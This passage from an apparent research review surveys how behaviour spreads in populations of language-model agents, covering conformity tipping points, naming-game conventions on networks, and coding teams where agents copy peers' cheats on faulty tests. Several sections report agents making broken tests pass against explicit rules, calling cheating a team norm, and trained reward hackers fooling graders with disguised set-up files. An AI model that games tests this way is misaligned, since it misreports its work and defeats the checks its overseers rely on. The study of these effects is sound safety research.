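| Public goods | 64 | GPT, Selfish (65%) | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 4 | GPT, Selfish (38%) | 18% | 57% |
| Collective risk | 64 | GPT, Selfish (80%) | 9% | 23% |
| Common pool | 4 | Gemini, Collective (43%) | 56% | 91% |
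| Common pool | 64 | Claude, Selfish (38%) | 19% | 15% |

In large groups, selfish strategies took over and welfare collapsed in all three games. Small groups did better, but copying did not clearly favour the Collective attitude. Half the users would be Collective if payoffs made no difference, and only the common pool game ended with a larger share. Even in that game, selection mostly favoured one model, Gemini, rather than the Collective attitude. Gemini made up 84% of the population, split almost evenly between attitudes, and its strategies kept the resource in good condition in groups of four under either attitude.

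Willis and colleagues suggest that small groups sustain cooperation because some consist entirely of Collective agents and do very well. If half the users are Collective, an agent's three partners will all be Collective in one case in eight, but 63 partners almost never will. Being lucky enough to join such a group does not seem essential, because the results barely changed when each agent played 16 games per generation instead of four. The ability to respond to others probably matters more. In the public goods game, an agent that never contributes earns more on average than one that always does, even in groups of four, so unconditional contributors should lose in small groups too. Most of the models' Collective strategies instead contributed if enough others had done so in the previous round.

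Selection in these runs was fairly weak. Willis and colleagues scaled payoffs from 0 to 1 and set the selection strength, s, to 1, so a user with the lowest possible payoff copied a user with the highest only 73% of the time. Stronger selection generally left fewer Collective users.

The software chose both the groups and the peers to copy at random, so the population was well-mixed. Small groups that keep changing members differ from small neighbourhoods in a fixed network, so the results don't show the effect of clustering. The copying rule was also an assumption. The language models wrote the strategies, but neither they nor real users decided whom to imitate.

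### Attackers and defenders on a lattice

*Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (Bashir, Shamszaman and colleagues, 2026) studies pairwise copying on a network, but with simple programmed agents instead of language models. Each agent's strategy determines whether it attacks others and whether it defends itself. Attacking a defended agent loses more than it gains on average when the defence works with a probability above 1 − (cost of attack)/(gain from a successful attack). If an attack costs 0.4 and a successful one gains 1, the defence must work more than 60% of the time.

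Bashir and colleagues compared a well-mixed population with a square lattice where every agent has four neighbours. In the well-mixed population, attackers and defenders coexisted under a wide range of costs and defence strengths. On the lattice, agents that defended without attacking dominated a much larger part of that range, with sharp boundaries between the outcomes. They attribute this to patches of neighbouring defenders that attackers could not invade.

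The comparison does not establish that explanation, because the lattice had 10,000 agents and the well-mixed population only 100, and chance has far more influence in a small population. If everyone defends, and the defence is 10 percentage points more effective than it needs to be, the model's formulas give not attacking a payoff about 0.05 higher per encounter. At the study's selection strength of 0.1, a well-mixed population of 100 that could only switch between attacking and not attacking would still spend about 40% of its time attacking. With 10,000 well-mixed agents, that share would be practically zero. Selection was also stronger on the lattice, because agents there added up their payoffs from four neighbours, while the well-mixed agents used an average. Both differences would sharpen the boundaries even if the links had no effect.

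The study doesn't test network clustering either, because a square lattice has none. The "defensive clusters" are patches of similar agents. Bashir and colleagues leave random, small-world and hub-dominated networks to future work.

None of these studies lets language-model agents choose whom to copy on a clustered network. Such a test would need to compare the clustered network with a random one of the same size and degree, adding up payoffs the same way in both. Researchers could start with single agents, showing each one its neighbours' strategies and scores and recording which it copies. An agent that weighs all its neighbours' scores would be closer to death-birth updating, where links can protect cooperation, than one that compares itself with a single neighbour.

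## Following the majority: tipping points in mixed groups and on networks

Agents can also adopt a behaviour because most others show it, whether or not it benefits them. This conformity helps a harmful behaviour spread once it is common but hinders it while it is rare. A population can therefore end up in either of two stable states, depending on its history.

### Conformity against built-in bias

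De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, measured this pull in nine language models. They usually ran 50 copies of one model and gave them a choice of two opposing opinions, such as "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels". At each step, the software picked one agent at random, showed it a shuffled list of the other 49 agents' opinions and asked which opinion it would support. The agents had no memory and did not see their own previous answers. Most of the 100 opinion pairs concerned political or social issues, but a few were harmless, such as cats and dogs.

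Let m be the balance of opinion, which is the share of agents supporting the first opinion minus the share supporting the second. It is 1 if everyone supports the first, −1 if everyone supports the second and 0 if they split evenly. For almost all models and pairs, the chance that an agent chose the first opinion closely followed the curve

P(m) = (1 + tanh(B(m + h)))/2.

The function tanh rises from −1 to 1 in an S shape. B measures conformity. At B = 0 an agent ignores the list and chooses either opinion with equal probability, and at high values it follows even a small majority. The built-in bias, h, works like an extra majority that the agent always adds to the one it sees. With B = 2 and h = 0.2, an agent chooses the first opinion 69% of the time when the others split evenly, but 4% of the time when all the others support the second.

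A mean-field model suits this set-up because every agent sees nearly the same list. Counting the first opinion as 1 and the second as −1, an agent's average choice is 2P(m) − 1. The balance stops moving when it equals that average:

m = tanh(B(m + h)).

For B = 2 and h = 0.2, the equation has three solutions.

| Balance m | Share supporting the disfavoured opinion | Behaviour of the population |
|---|---|---|
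| 0.98 | 1% | Stable |
| −0.43 | 72% | Tipping point: the population moves away from it in either direction |
| −0.87 | 94% | Stable |

A population that starts with more than 72% support for the disfavoured opinion moves to 94% and stays there, even though each of its agents leans the other way. At h = 0.3, only the solution near 1 remains, so the population returns to the favoured opinion from any start. The change happens where the tipping point and the trapped state merge, which is at

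|h| = √(1 − 1/B) − (1/B) artanh √(1 − 1/B),

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. For B = 2, this gives 0.71 − 0.44 = 0.27. Trapping is therefore possible at h = 0.2 but not at h = 0.3. The boundary rises to 0.43 at B = 3, and there is no trap at all if B is 1 or less.

In populations of Gemma 3 27B, a mid-sized open model, the starting majority could change the outcome on one topic but not on another. When the choice was between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", populations that started evenly split always settled on self-identification. When 70% of agents started with biological sex classification, some runs ended with each opinion, and when 90% did, nearly all runs stayed with it. When the choice was between renewable energy and fossil fuels, populations always returned to renewable energy.

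The fitted values of B and h put more than 60% of opinion pairs inside the trapping region for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 30% for GPT-5 mini. Smaller models such as Llama 3.1 8B conformed less and had fewer such pairs. To check the boundary, De Marzo and colleagues took 20 random pairs per model and ran each ten times, starting with 95% support for the disfavoured opinion. The boundary separated the pairs that stayed trapped from those that recovered. These percentages are the shares of opinion pairs on which a population could get stuck. They don't measure how often this would happen, because a population inside the region still needs something to push it past the tipping point.

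The equation also leaves out chance, which can free a small population. Under the same rule, with B = 2 and h = 0.2, and with each agent answering once per round on average, random swings would free 50 agents after roughly 100 rounds, but 500 agents only after billions. Larger populations may also conform slightly more. In tests with 20 to 500 agents, B stayed level or rose with group size, while the bias tended to shrink.

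### Committed agents and hysteresis

Committed agents, which always state the same opinion, can tip a group towards that opinion. De Marzo and colleagues added 35 committed agents that supported biological sex classification to a group of 50 ordinary Gemma agents. The ordinary agents adopted that opinion and kept it after the committed agents were removed. For the energy pair, even 225 committed agents had no lasting effect.

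Pushing a population into the trap and getting it out can take very different numbers of committed agents. With B = 2 and h = 0.2, about 20 committed agents per 50 ordinary ones remove the favoured state. After they leave, 94% of the population still holds the disfavoured opinion. About two committed agents on the other side would then be enough to bring the population back, because the built-in bias helps them. For some pairs in the experiments, committed agents numbering less than 10% of the population were enough to tip it the wrong way.

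This dependence on history is called hysteresis. The researchers tested for it by moving gradually from 30 committed agents on one side to 30 on the other, and then back. At the same number of committed agents, the population held opposite opinions depending on the direction of change. But it had only 50 steps to adjust at each level. If a step is one agent's answer, as it is elsewhere in the paper, each agent answered about once before the level changed, and a slow response alone could explain part of the difference between the two directions. The experiment in which the committed agents left is better evidence that the population really gets trapped.

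Resetting agents one at a time would not contain the opinion here, because they have no memory to clear and the next list they see restores it. An operator would have to change enough agents at once to bring support for the disfavoured opinion from 94% to below 72%, or stop showing agents the list. A minority that posts more often than others can also fill enough of the list to look like a majority.

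### From opinions to conduct

A declared opinion is weak evidence about harmful conduct. The agents had no task, and their choice of opinion had no consequences for them. Extended reasoning was also off or at its minimum in the models that offered it. In this work, "misaligned" means only that a group settles on the opposite of what it would choose from an even start, so a population that leans towards cats but gets stuck on dogs counts as misaligned.

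Models that companies have trained to refuse a harmful act should have a strong bias against it, and in theory a strong enough bias prevents trapping. But training does not always produce one. Vaid's gpt-4.1 agents copied a single accepted cheat. Researchers also cannot assume that values of B and h fitted to lists of opinions apply to code or tool use. When De Marzo and colleagues reworded the introduction to the list, the curve kept its shape, but B and h shifted enough to move some pairs across the boundary. Researchers could measure both values for conduct by showing agents work records in which different shares of their team-mates had cheated.

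### When agents give reasons

In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) let agents argue for their positions and limited which others each agent heard. They simulated about 10,000 groups, most with 32 agents. Each group spent eight rounds discussing either a mathematics problem with two options or a political statement. Each agent had its own background or expertise. In every round, it read short messages from its neighbours, sorted by whether the connection was "friendly" or "unfriendly", and then answered again.

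Their fitted rule has the same S shape as the conformity curve, but the pull comes from particular neighbours. Counting one answer as +1 and the other as −1, agent i gives the first answer with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−(aFᵢ + dUᵢ + gᵢ))),

where Fᵢ is the sum of its friendly neighbours' answers, Uᵢ is the sum for its unfriendly ones and gᵢ is its own leaning. The weight of a friendly neighbour, a, was between 1.0 and 3.0 across models and question types. The weight of an unfriendly one, d, was between −0.5 and 0.7. Unfriendly neighbours rarely pushed an agent away with much force, so the groups moved towards consensus more readily than towards two opposed camps.

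The content of the answers also mattered. On mathematics problems, a neighbour with the correct answer influenced agents more than one with a wrong answer, by about a tenth for friendly neighbours of GPT-4o-mini agents. Groups switched from wrong to correct answers more often than the reverse. A harmful error that agents can check may therefore be less likely to hold a majority than an arbitrary opinion. On political statements, which had no correct answer to check, three of the four models drifted towards the political right.

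El and colleagues compared their rule, in which each agent responds to its neighbours, with a mean-field version in which each agent responds to the average opinion of the whole group. On their scale, a rule that predicts no change from one round to the next scores 50%. The neighbour-based rule scored 61–77% when it forecast whole discussions among new groups from the opening answers alone. It beat the mean-field version by 20 points for GPT-4o-mini on political statements, but by less than half a point for Gemma and Llama on mathematics. The mean-field version also ignored which links were unfriendly, so even the 20-point lead doesn't show how much it matters who is linked to whom.

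They had fitted the rule for GPT-4o-mini only on random networks, but they also applied it to square and triangular lattices. Its forecasts of whole discussions were better on the square lattice than on random networks and worse on the triangular one, where they scored 73% on political statements and 60% on mathematics. Triangles may make forecasting harder, but the lattices also differ from random networks in other ways, such as their number of links. The rule still worked in a larger group of newer models, scoring 67–70% on whole discussions among 32 agents running GPT-5.6 Sol and 32 running DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

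### Conventions and group size

Agents can end up following a majority without seeing one. In the naming game, two agents meet and each chooses a word. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers only its last few meetings. As a word becomes common, it appears more often in those memories, so agents are more likely to choose it, and eventually the whole population may use it.

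*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to run this game in very large populations with little computation. An agent that chooses between two words and remembers up to five meetings has only 1,365 possible memories, so the researchers recorded how likely a model was to choose each word for each memory. The simulated agents then drew their choices from these probabilities, without calling the model again. Simulations with live models gave closely matching results. The study tested Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Phi-4 on eleven word pairs from a test for stereotypes.

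Larger groups were more predictable. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", the share of runs ending in "African" rose from 63% to 72%, 98% and 100% as the population grew. Above a certain size, every run that reached consensus ended with the same word. In a small group, a word that gets ahead by chance in the first few meetings can fill most agents' memories within a few rounds, but in a large group these chance effects average out.

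At that population size and above, the mean-field equations, which track the share of agents with each possible memory, predicted the outcome correctly. The size ranged from two agents for one Llama pair to about 10,000 for one QwQ pair, so there is no general number of agents above which a mean-field model is safe to use. Full agreement can be stable on both options, and the starting point then determines which one the population reaches.

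Tests on single agents or small teams can mislead for the same reason. A Llama agent on its own preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". A mild tendency in a team of 24 can become a certainty among thousands. The agents were choosing between arbitrary words rather than harmful acts, so these results don't show which harmful behaviours group size affects.

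### Leaving the well-mixed case

Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, placed the same recorded agents on networks of 1,000 to 100,000. They compared a well-mixed population with three kinds of network:

- a random regular network of degree four
- a network with nearly equal degrees, averaging 4.8
- a network with hubs, in which about half the agents have four or five neighbours, a few have up to 100 and the average is 8.6

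Agents usually took longer to agree when they had fewer links. For three of the four models, they agreed fastest in the well-mixed population and slowest on the random regular network. QwQ agents took between 1.3 and 12.2 times as long on the random regular network as in the well-mixed population, depending on the word pair. With 16 neighbours each, they never took more than 1.8 times as long. Llama did not follow this order, and for three of its word pairs the order was reversed.

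The researchers then measured how many committed agents it takes to overturn an established convention. All the other agents started out agreeing on that convention, with memories full of successful meetings. The critical share is the smallest share of committed agents that overturned the convention in at least half of 200 runs, with 10,000 agents in total in each. This share depended heavily on where the committed agents were in the network. The table gives medians over all models, word pairs and directions. It also gives the share of all link ends that the committed agents would hold, calculated from the networks' degree distributions by counting k ends for an agent with k links.

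| Position of the committed agents | Critical share, network with hubs | Link ends held | Critical share, nearly equal degrees | Link ends held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most connected | 2.6% | 16% | 6.4% | 13% |
| Random | 16.0% | 16% | 12.8% | 13% |
| Least connected | 34.9% | 17% | 15.4% | 13% |

On the network with hubs, the critical share of committed agents varies by a factor of 13 depending on their position, but the share of link ends they hold hardly changes. Committed agents therefore seem to matter in proportion to how often others meet them. This is also the assumption behind a mean-field model with unequal degrees, so counting links may be enough to estimate the effect of position. An operator who wants to protect a population using only a few safeguards would put them on the hubs first.

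The critical share varied widely around the medians, however. In 15 cases, all involving Llama, the established convention collapsed without any committed agents. In seven others, it collapsed only when every agent was committed. The 16% figure therefore cannot be used to predict the critical share for a particular model or behaviour.

Conventions also tended to look more robust in well-mixed tests than they were on networks. With committed agents placed at random, Phi-4's stronger conventions (the ones its well-mixed populations preferred) gave way when a median of 29% of agents were committed in a well-mixed population, but 13% on the random regular network. For GPT-4o, the figures were 17% and 12%. A likely reason is that fixed links expose some agents to the same committed neighbours repeatedly. If 12% of agents are committed, about 7% of agents with four neighbours have at least two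 committed ones, and hear the new word in at least half their meetings. Once they switch, they can help convert their other neighbours. Llama's stronger conventions showed the opposite pattern, giving way at 24% in the well-mixed population and 31% on the network.

### Fixed links against reshuffled links

On a fixed network, agents that meet repeatedly fill each other's memories, which breaks the independence that mean-field models assume. Passaro and colleagues tested how much this matters by reshuffling every link before every meeting. Each agent kept the same number of links but met a new partner each time, so neighbours had no shared history and the independence assumption held. For a random regular network, the mean-field equations with reshuffled links are identical to those for a well-mixed population, however many links each agent has. Any difference between a fixed and a reshuffled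 network must therefore come from repeated contact between the same agents.

The network sometimes determined whether agents reached consensus at all. Llama agents choosing between "young" and "old" never reached consensus in well-mixed populations of 1,000 or more. On the fixed random regular network, they reached it in every run, typically within 80 rounds, but they never did when the links were reshuffled. A mean-field model would have wrongly predicted permanent disagreement on the fixed network. Even with fixed links, though, Llama agents choosing between "more" and "less" failed to agree in almost every run.

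Lasting contact between the same agents can also change which convention wins. GPT-4o agents choosing between "she" and "he" always settled on "she" in a well-mixed population of 100,000 and always on "he" on the random regular network of the same size. The winning word changed in only two of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that reached consensus everywhere, but in both cases the effect grew with population size, so small populations do not explain it.

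For most word pairs, reshuffling changed only the speed of consensus. On the network with hubs, it made consensus faster in 31 of 42 cases and slower in three. The typical reduction in time was 14%, rising to 45% among the ten slowest cases. Fixed neighbours help agents with few links agree early on, but their agreements may conflict with those elsewhere, and the population then needs time to resolve the conflict. Passaro and colleagues suggest using a pair approximation to account for such local agreement.

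The three networks differ in density and in how unequal their degrees are, but all of them link agents at random and have almost no triangles, so these comparisons don't measure the effect of clustering. Reshuffling a clustered network would not isolate that effect either, because it would remove both the triangles and the lasting contact between agents. Separating their effects would require a fixed random network with the same degrees.

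### Clusters that keep their own convention

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, did vary clustering, though on a much smaller scale. They ran live Gemini 2.0 Flash agents on eight networks of 16 agents, where each agent had three neighbours. Four networks had short paths and little clustering. The other four had longer paths, more clustering or both, and the paper calls them "centralized" although none has hubs. The agents chose among ten letters and remembered their last two, five or ten meetings. Each combination of network and memory length had 18 runs of 1,600 meetings.

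More conventions survived in the clustered group of networks at every memory length, and longer memory preserved more of them in both groups. Memory had opposite effects on how quickly a population settled into its final pattern:

| Meetings remembered | Meetings until settled, short paths and little clustering | Meetings until settled, longer paths or more clustering |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 419 | 926 |
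| 10 | 615 | 190 |

When a population in the right-hand column settles quickly, it has usually split into clusters that use different letters. Agents with long memories keep using the letter that works with their neighbours. Most meetings still succeed (89% with a memory of ten), so an operator who checked only whether pairs of agents cooperate would miss the split.

Within a network, agents coordinated better when their neighbours were linked to one another. Based on the fitted slopes, each additional link among an agent's three neighbours was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points higher when agents had a memory of two, and about 13 points higher when they had a memory of ten. Agents that connected separate parts of a network did worse because they met partners with conflicting conventions. These two findings overlap, since agents in tight clusters rarely connect separate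 parts of a network.

Clustering and path length changed together, as in Vaid's comparison, so either could explain why more conventions survived. Some of the splits might also have disappeared in longer runs. If the splits last, a harmful convention that arose in one cluster would have trouble taking over the population, but it would also be hard to remove, because agents in that cluster mostly meet others that already follow it.

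## Experiments in which agents see one another's work

The agents in the conformity experiments chose opinions and words that had no consequences for them. Coding teams test harmful conduct more directly, because an agent can break an explicit rule and its team-mates can read how it did so. The largest body of such work is Vaid's 17 preregistered experiments, which included 20,111 agent sessions.

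### A faulty test and a team record

The faulty-test problems came from a set called ImpossibleBench. The instructions forbade agents to change or bypass the tests or to write code for particular test inputs. They told any agent that couldn't finish to write ABORT and explain why. An honest agent could therefore report the fault or submit correct code that failed the test. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass.

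Agents in teams could also open a record of the code their team-mates had submitted in the previous round. In most conditions, software labelled an entry "accepted" if the code passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't. The record therefore showed cheating as accepted and honest work as rejected.

Most experiments used gpt-5.6-luna, an OpenAI model. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated, compared with 94% of team members who had seen an accepted cheat. Most agents copied a cheat even when the software had labelled it rejected. When an AI reviewer read the code and rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents who saw a cheat in the record also cheated.

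A program flagged suspected cheats, and language models that didn't know the experimental condition read every flagged submission and a tenth of the rest. Relying on models is less worrying here than on a matter of opinion, because a cheat has to pass a test that correct code fails. The models confirmed 78% of the flags in the first experiment. Vaid then improved the program, and they confirmed at least 99% in each of the next six experiments.

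Nearly half of the 20,111 sessions come from 12 networks, where each agent counts as one session per round and agents influence one another, so the total overstates how much independent evidence there is. The paper is a November 2026 preprint that no journal has reviewed. In its favour, Vaid fixed the sample size, the analysis and a predicted range for each result before each experiment began.

### The first cheat does most of the work

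One experiment varied the number of accepted cheats in the record from zero to three, with 78 agents at each step. The last column shows the expected effect of three cheats if each had the same independent chance of converting the agent as the first.

| Model | No cheats | One cheat | Three cheats | Three cheats, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% | 100% |
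| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% | 89% |

These curves show the opposite of complex contagion. For gpt-5.6-terra, the second and third cheats added even less than simple contagion predicts. Some problems may be hard to cheat on regardless of how many examples an agent sees, or the model may consistently refuse to cheat on certain problems. In either case, repeated exposure has little effect, so clustering should hinder the spread of this behaviour.

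The high starting rate for gpt-5.6-luna probably comes from the sentence about acceptance in the instructions, which also led 44% of lone agents to cheat.

Agents also copied cheating code more often when another agent had written it (48 of 84 cases) than when the experimenter had (11 of 84). Experiments that plant artificial examples may therefore underestimate how well real ones spread. Presenting the cheat as a team-mate's work had a smaller effect. All 84 agents copied an accepted cheat presented as a team-mate's, and 72 of 84 copied the identical code presented as their own earlier attempt.

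### Permission or method

An accepted cheat could influence an agent both by showing that the system tolerates cheating and by providing working code for a problem that honest code can't pass. Vaid tried to separate these two effects by editing the record.

| Change | Model | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the labels | gpt-5.6-luna | 96% | 88% |
| Remove the sentence explaining acceptance | gpt-5.6-luna | 96% | 81% |
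| Add that an audit reversed the acceptance | gpt-5.6-luna | 96% | 68% |
| Add that the test is known to be faulty | gpt-5.6-luna | 95% | 81% |
| Add that the test is known to be faulty | gpt-4.1 | 86% | 44% |
| Add that the test is known to be faulty | gpt-5.6-terra | 61% | 32% |
| Add that the record is for information only | gpt-4.1 | 86% | 80% |

Permission affected how often agents copied the cheat, since the rates changed while the code stayed the same. Pooled across experiments, the odds of copying were about 22 times as high for an accepted cheat as for one that was unlabelled, rejected or reversed. But two thirds of agents still cheated after seeing the audit line, which also reported that the first cheater had been penalised. In another experiment, 64% of agents copied when the record had neither labels nor the sentence about acceptance. Most gpt-5.6-luna agents seem to copy a cheat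 if it works, and most of the others seem to copy it if it has also been approved.

Vaid also trained a probe on the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, to detect when the model had been told that cheating was allowed. On a scale where 0 means working alone and 1 means having explicit permission, agents that saw a cheat labelled as accepted scored 0.49, and agents that saw the same cheat without labels scored 0.35. The margins of error overlap, so this result adds little to the label experiments.

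The AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but these stayed in the record, where the next agent could learn from them. Vaid did not test whether deleting rejected work would stop the copying.

### Warnings before and after acceptance

Honest agents can also reduce the spread of cheating. In a team whose record had no labels, 64% of agents copied a cheat. When an honest agent posted a chat message naming the faulty test and the rule, 21% did. Agents copied the cheat from the code alone, and a message from the cheater endorsing its own approach made no difference.

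After the same warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one labelled as accepted. An honest agent's ABORT note in the record had even less effect. With the note present, 78 of 84 agents copied an accepted cheat, compared with 81 without it.

Repeating the warning reduced cheating further when the cheat had not yet been accepted. With one cheater among six team-mates and no labels, 61 of 80 agents (76%) cheated without a warning, 12 (15%) did after one warning and 2 after two. In a large random network with six neighbours per agent, the percolation threshold would be 20% if each cheater had only one chance to convert each neighbour. A single cheat would therefore die out at the 15% rate. When the warning was about an accepted cheat, 82% of agents still copied it, which is far above the threshold.

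This may help explain an observation about teams of research agents. In *A case study on emergent cheating and whistleblowing in autonomous research swarms*, Vaid, Paglieri and colleagues (2026) saw agents report a cheat to the others but lack the tools to stop it spreading. They suggest that such warnings fail once the system has accepted the cheat. It is equally possible that any warning is too weak without the power to remove the cheating work or reverse its score.

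### Networks of 256 agents

Vaid tested whether one agent's cheating would spread, using 12 networks of 256 agents. In each network, one planted agent cheated in every round, 64 planted agents submitted correct code, and the other 191 agents were live sessions of gpt-5.6-luna. Each live agent saw the code its six neighbours had written in the previous round, without labels. The agents were linked either in a triangular lattice or in a network made by reshuffling the lattice's links. The planted honest agents either stayed silent or posted warnings.

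Judging by the session counts, eight networks worked on one problem and four on another. On the second problem, there was no cheating in any of the 3,055 sessions, even though every network contained a planted cheater. All the evidence that cheating spread through these networks therefore comes from a single programming problem.

On that problem, when the honest agents stayed silent, the share of live agents cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When the honest agents gave warnings, the share in that later round was 12%.

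The planted cheater can't have started all of the cheating. At most six live agents could see its code in the first round, but 21 agents cheated (11% of 191), so at least 15 did so without having seen anyone else cheat. A cheat on the lattice can spread one step per round, so in four rounds it can reach 60 other positions, about 45 of which would hold live agents. But by the last round, 26% of live agents in the clustered networks were cheating, or about 50 per network. That is slightly more than if every live agent within reach had copied the planted cheat.

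In a follow-up experiment on the source of the extra cheating, 0 of 155 agents cheated in teams of 7 with an empty record, and 2 of 159 did in teams of 256, so team size was not responsible. When the record showed six honest team-mates whose code had failed, 14% of agents cheated. In the networks, the silent honest agents probably made others more likely to cheat, because their failed code showed that correct solutions didn't pass.

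Across the networks, 44% of agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those with none. This comparison probably exaggerates the influence of neighbours, because cheating neighbours were not assigned at random. In networks or rounds where cheating was common for any reason, agents were more likely both to have a cheating neighbour and to cheat. Neighbours could also copy an agent that had cheated on its own, and they would then count as its cheating neighbours in the next round. The experiments with planted records are better evidence that seeing others cheat causes agents to cheat.

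### Clustered against random links

Cheating was more common in the random networks (34%) than in the clustered ones (26%), as theory predicts for a behaviour that agents copy after one exposure. Vaid says the design had little power to detect this difference. The two percentages average to 30%, the level of cheating in the last round in the four networks with silent honest agents, so they probably come from those networks. That would leave only two networks of each kind to compare, which would explain the low power.

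The 382 live agents of each kind are not independent, because one early cheat can lead to a dozen later ones. A test that treated them as independent would find the eight-point difference statistically significant, but the fair comparison is between two networks of one kind and two of the other. If the final share varied by about eight percentage points from one network to the next, a study would need roughly 16 networks of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size.

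The spontaneous cheating also reduced the effect that clustering could have. With about 22 cheaters scattered through a network in the first round, 42% of agents would have a cheating neighbour whether the links were clustered or random. Cheating that starts in many places doesn't need long-range links to reach distant agents, and it can't stall, because new cheaters keep appearing outside the existing patches. A better test would use a problem on which agents never cheat unless they see another agent do it, and would run for more than four rounds. It would also need a third kind of network, built from tight groups joined at random, to separate the effect of clustering from that of path length.

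### When a peer only describes what it did

The size of the effect in Vaid's teams depends on agents seeing code they can use. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which agents saw no code they could use. Each of 420 teams had three live agents running the same model and one scripted member. Each agent had a different problem, and each problem came with a faulty test. In the team chat, the scripted member either said that it had cheated and that everyone did so, said that it had left the test failing and had explained this in its report, or stayed silent.

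| Model | Cheating with a silent peer | With an honest peer | With a cheating peer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78% | 45% | 98% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 78% | 73% | 90% |
| Kimi K3 | 83% | 73% | 77% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 98% | 98% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| All seven models | 63% | 56% | 66% |

On average, the cheating peer raised cheating by only three percentage points. Most of these models already cheated so often without the peer that their rates could not rise much. The instructions said that the task would be accepted when all tests passed, much like the sentence that made Vaid's lone agents cheat. They also said that three earlier attempts had failed. They forbade changing the test file but did not explicitly ban writing code for particular test inputs. Timing reduced the effect further. The scripted peer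 sent its message only after every agent had run its tests once, and by then 86% of GPT-5.6 Sol agents had already written a cheat. None of the GPT agents read the message.

DeepSeek, which was usually still undecided at that point, responded strongly in both directions. It alone accounts for two thirds of the average reduction caused by the honest peer. Seeing an honest agent explain its failing test reduced cheating here, but seeing honest code fail without explanation increased it in Vaid's follow-up.

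Agents picked up the peer's excuse as well as its cheating. Among agents that cheated, 14% described cheating as normal after hearing the cheating peer, compared with 3% after a silent one. For DeepSeek, the figures were 36% and 2%. Agents often presented cheating as a rule of their own group, and one Kimi agent wrote of "the team norm". Ozer and colleagues found no clear sign that agents passed the behaviour on to others, but only 60 of 1,260 live agents posted anything in the chat, so few could have done so. A shared record removes that obstacle because it publishes every agent's work automatically.

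### Which agents copy, and by what route

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, created a different kind of first cheater by training small open models with a grader that could be fooled until the models habitually fooled it. These "source" agents then worked alongside 14 "target" models that had not had this training. To cheat, one source usually added a file that looked like ordinary test set-up, while another used a bare command that had nothing to do with the task. The researchers counted a submission as a cheat only if it used a known trick, passed the weak grader and failed a stricter one. They checked 400 such cases by hand and confirmed that all were cheats.

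The targets could encounter the cheat when they saw ten of the source's passing solutions to other problems, revised their own code after it had failed, consulted a shared memory of past work, or followed a plan that the source had written. The table gives rates for the source that added the set-up file. The second column counts only problems on which the target's first attempt had failed, and the last column covers a single attempt at following the plan.

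| Target | Sees ten solutions | Sees ten solutions, then revises after failing | Shared memory | Follows a plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85% | 18% | 29% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17% | 44% | 11% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77% | 81% | 14% | 13% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 25% | 0% | Not tested |
| Qwen3-235B | 41% | 9% | 16% | 10% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 1% | 0% | 16% |

No single number describes how susceptible a model is. GPT-5.5 looked immune until it had failed and received the test output. Llama 3.3 70B almost never copied code but sometimes carried out a plan, perhaps because it couldn't work out or adapt the trick on its own. Hu and colleagues also note that low rates in general can reflect a lack of skill as well as good conduct. The bare command spread much less than the set-up file. With ten solutions in view, Claude Opus 4.7 copied the command 19% of the time and Gemini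 3.1 Pro 15%.

The order of companies appears to reverse between the studies, so they don't support a general ranking. In Vaid's experiments, every OpenAI model copied accepted cheats and Claude Opus 5.5 never did. In this study, Claude Opus 4.7 copied most and GPT-5.5 least. The two studies also tested different OpenAI and Anthropic models, and Claude Opus 5 already copied far less than Opus 4.7. Vaid's agents had an explicit rule against cheating and a test they couldn't pass without cheating, whereas the targets in this study had hard but solvable problems and no stated ban. Claude Opus 5.5 also refused to cheat in Ozer and colleagues' teams, where it reported the peer's cheating to the user in more than 90% of cases, so its resistance isn't limited to one set-up.

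### When a chain of copying grows

Hu and colleagues also tested whether cheating continues after the original cheater leaves. The first target read solutions from the source, the second read passing solutions from the first, and so on for six steps. On the full set of problems, cheats generally became less common, because the targets could solve many problems honestly and their correct solutions made up more of what the next target read. On problems that a model failed at least half the time, cheating persisted in several chains and increased in some.

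A short calculation explains the difference. Let x be the share of cheats among the passing solutions that one agent hands on, and suppose the next agent reads k of them, picked at random. If cheats are rare, it sees exactly one with a probability of about kx. It then cheats with probability θ. When it sees no cheats, it produces an ordinary passing solution with probability u. The share of cheats among the solutions it hands on is therefore about Rx, where

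R = kθ/u.

The share grows from a low level if R is above 1 and shrinks if R is below 1. At exactly 1, the outcome depends on how agents respond to seeing two or more cheats. With five solutions in view and θ = 0.1, R is 0.63 for an agent that solves 80% of its problems and 2 for one that solves 25%. So with the same willingness to cheat, cheating can die out on easy work and spread on hard work. Mean-field models of disease have no counterpart to u, because healthy people don't compete with sick people for the next person's attention.

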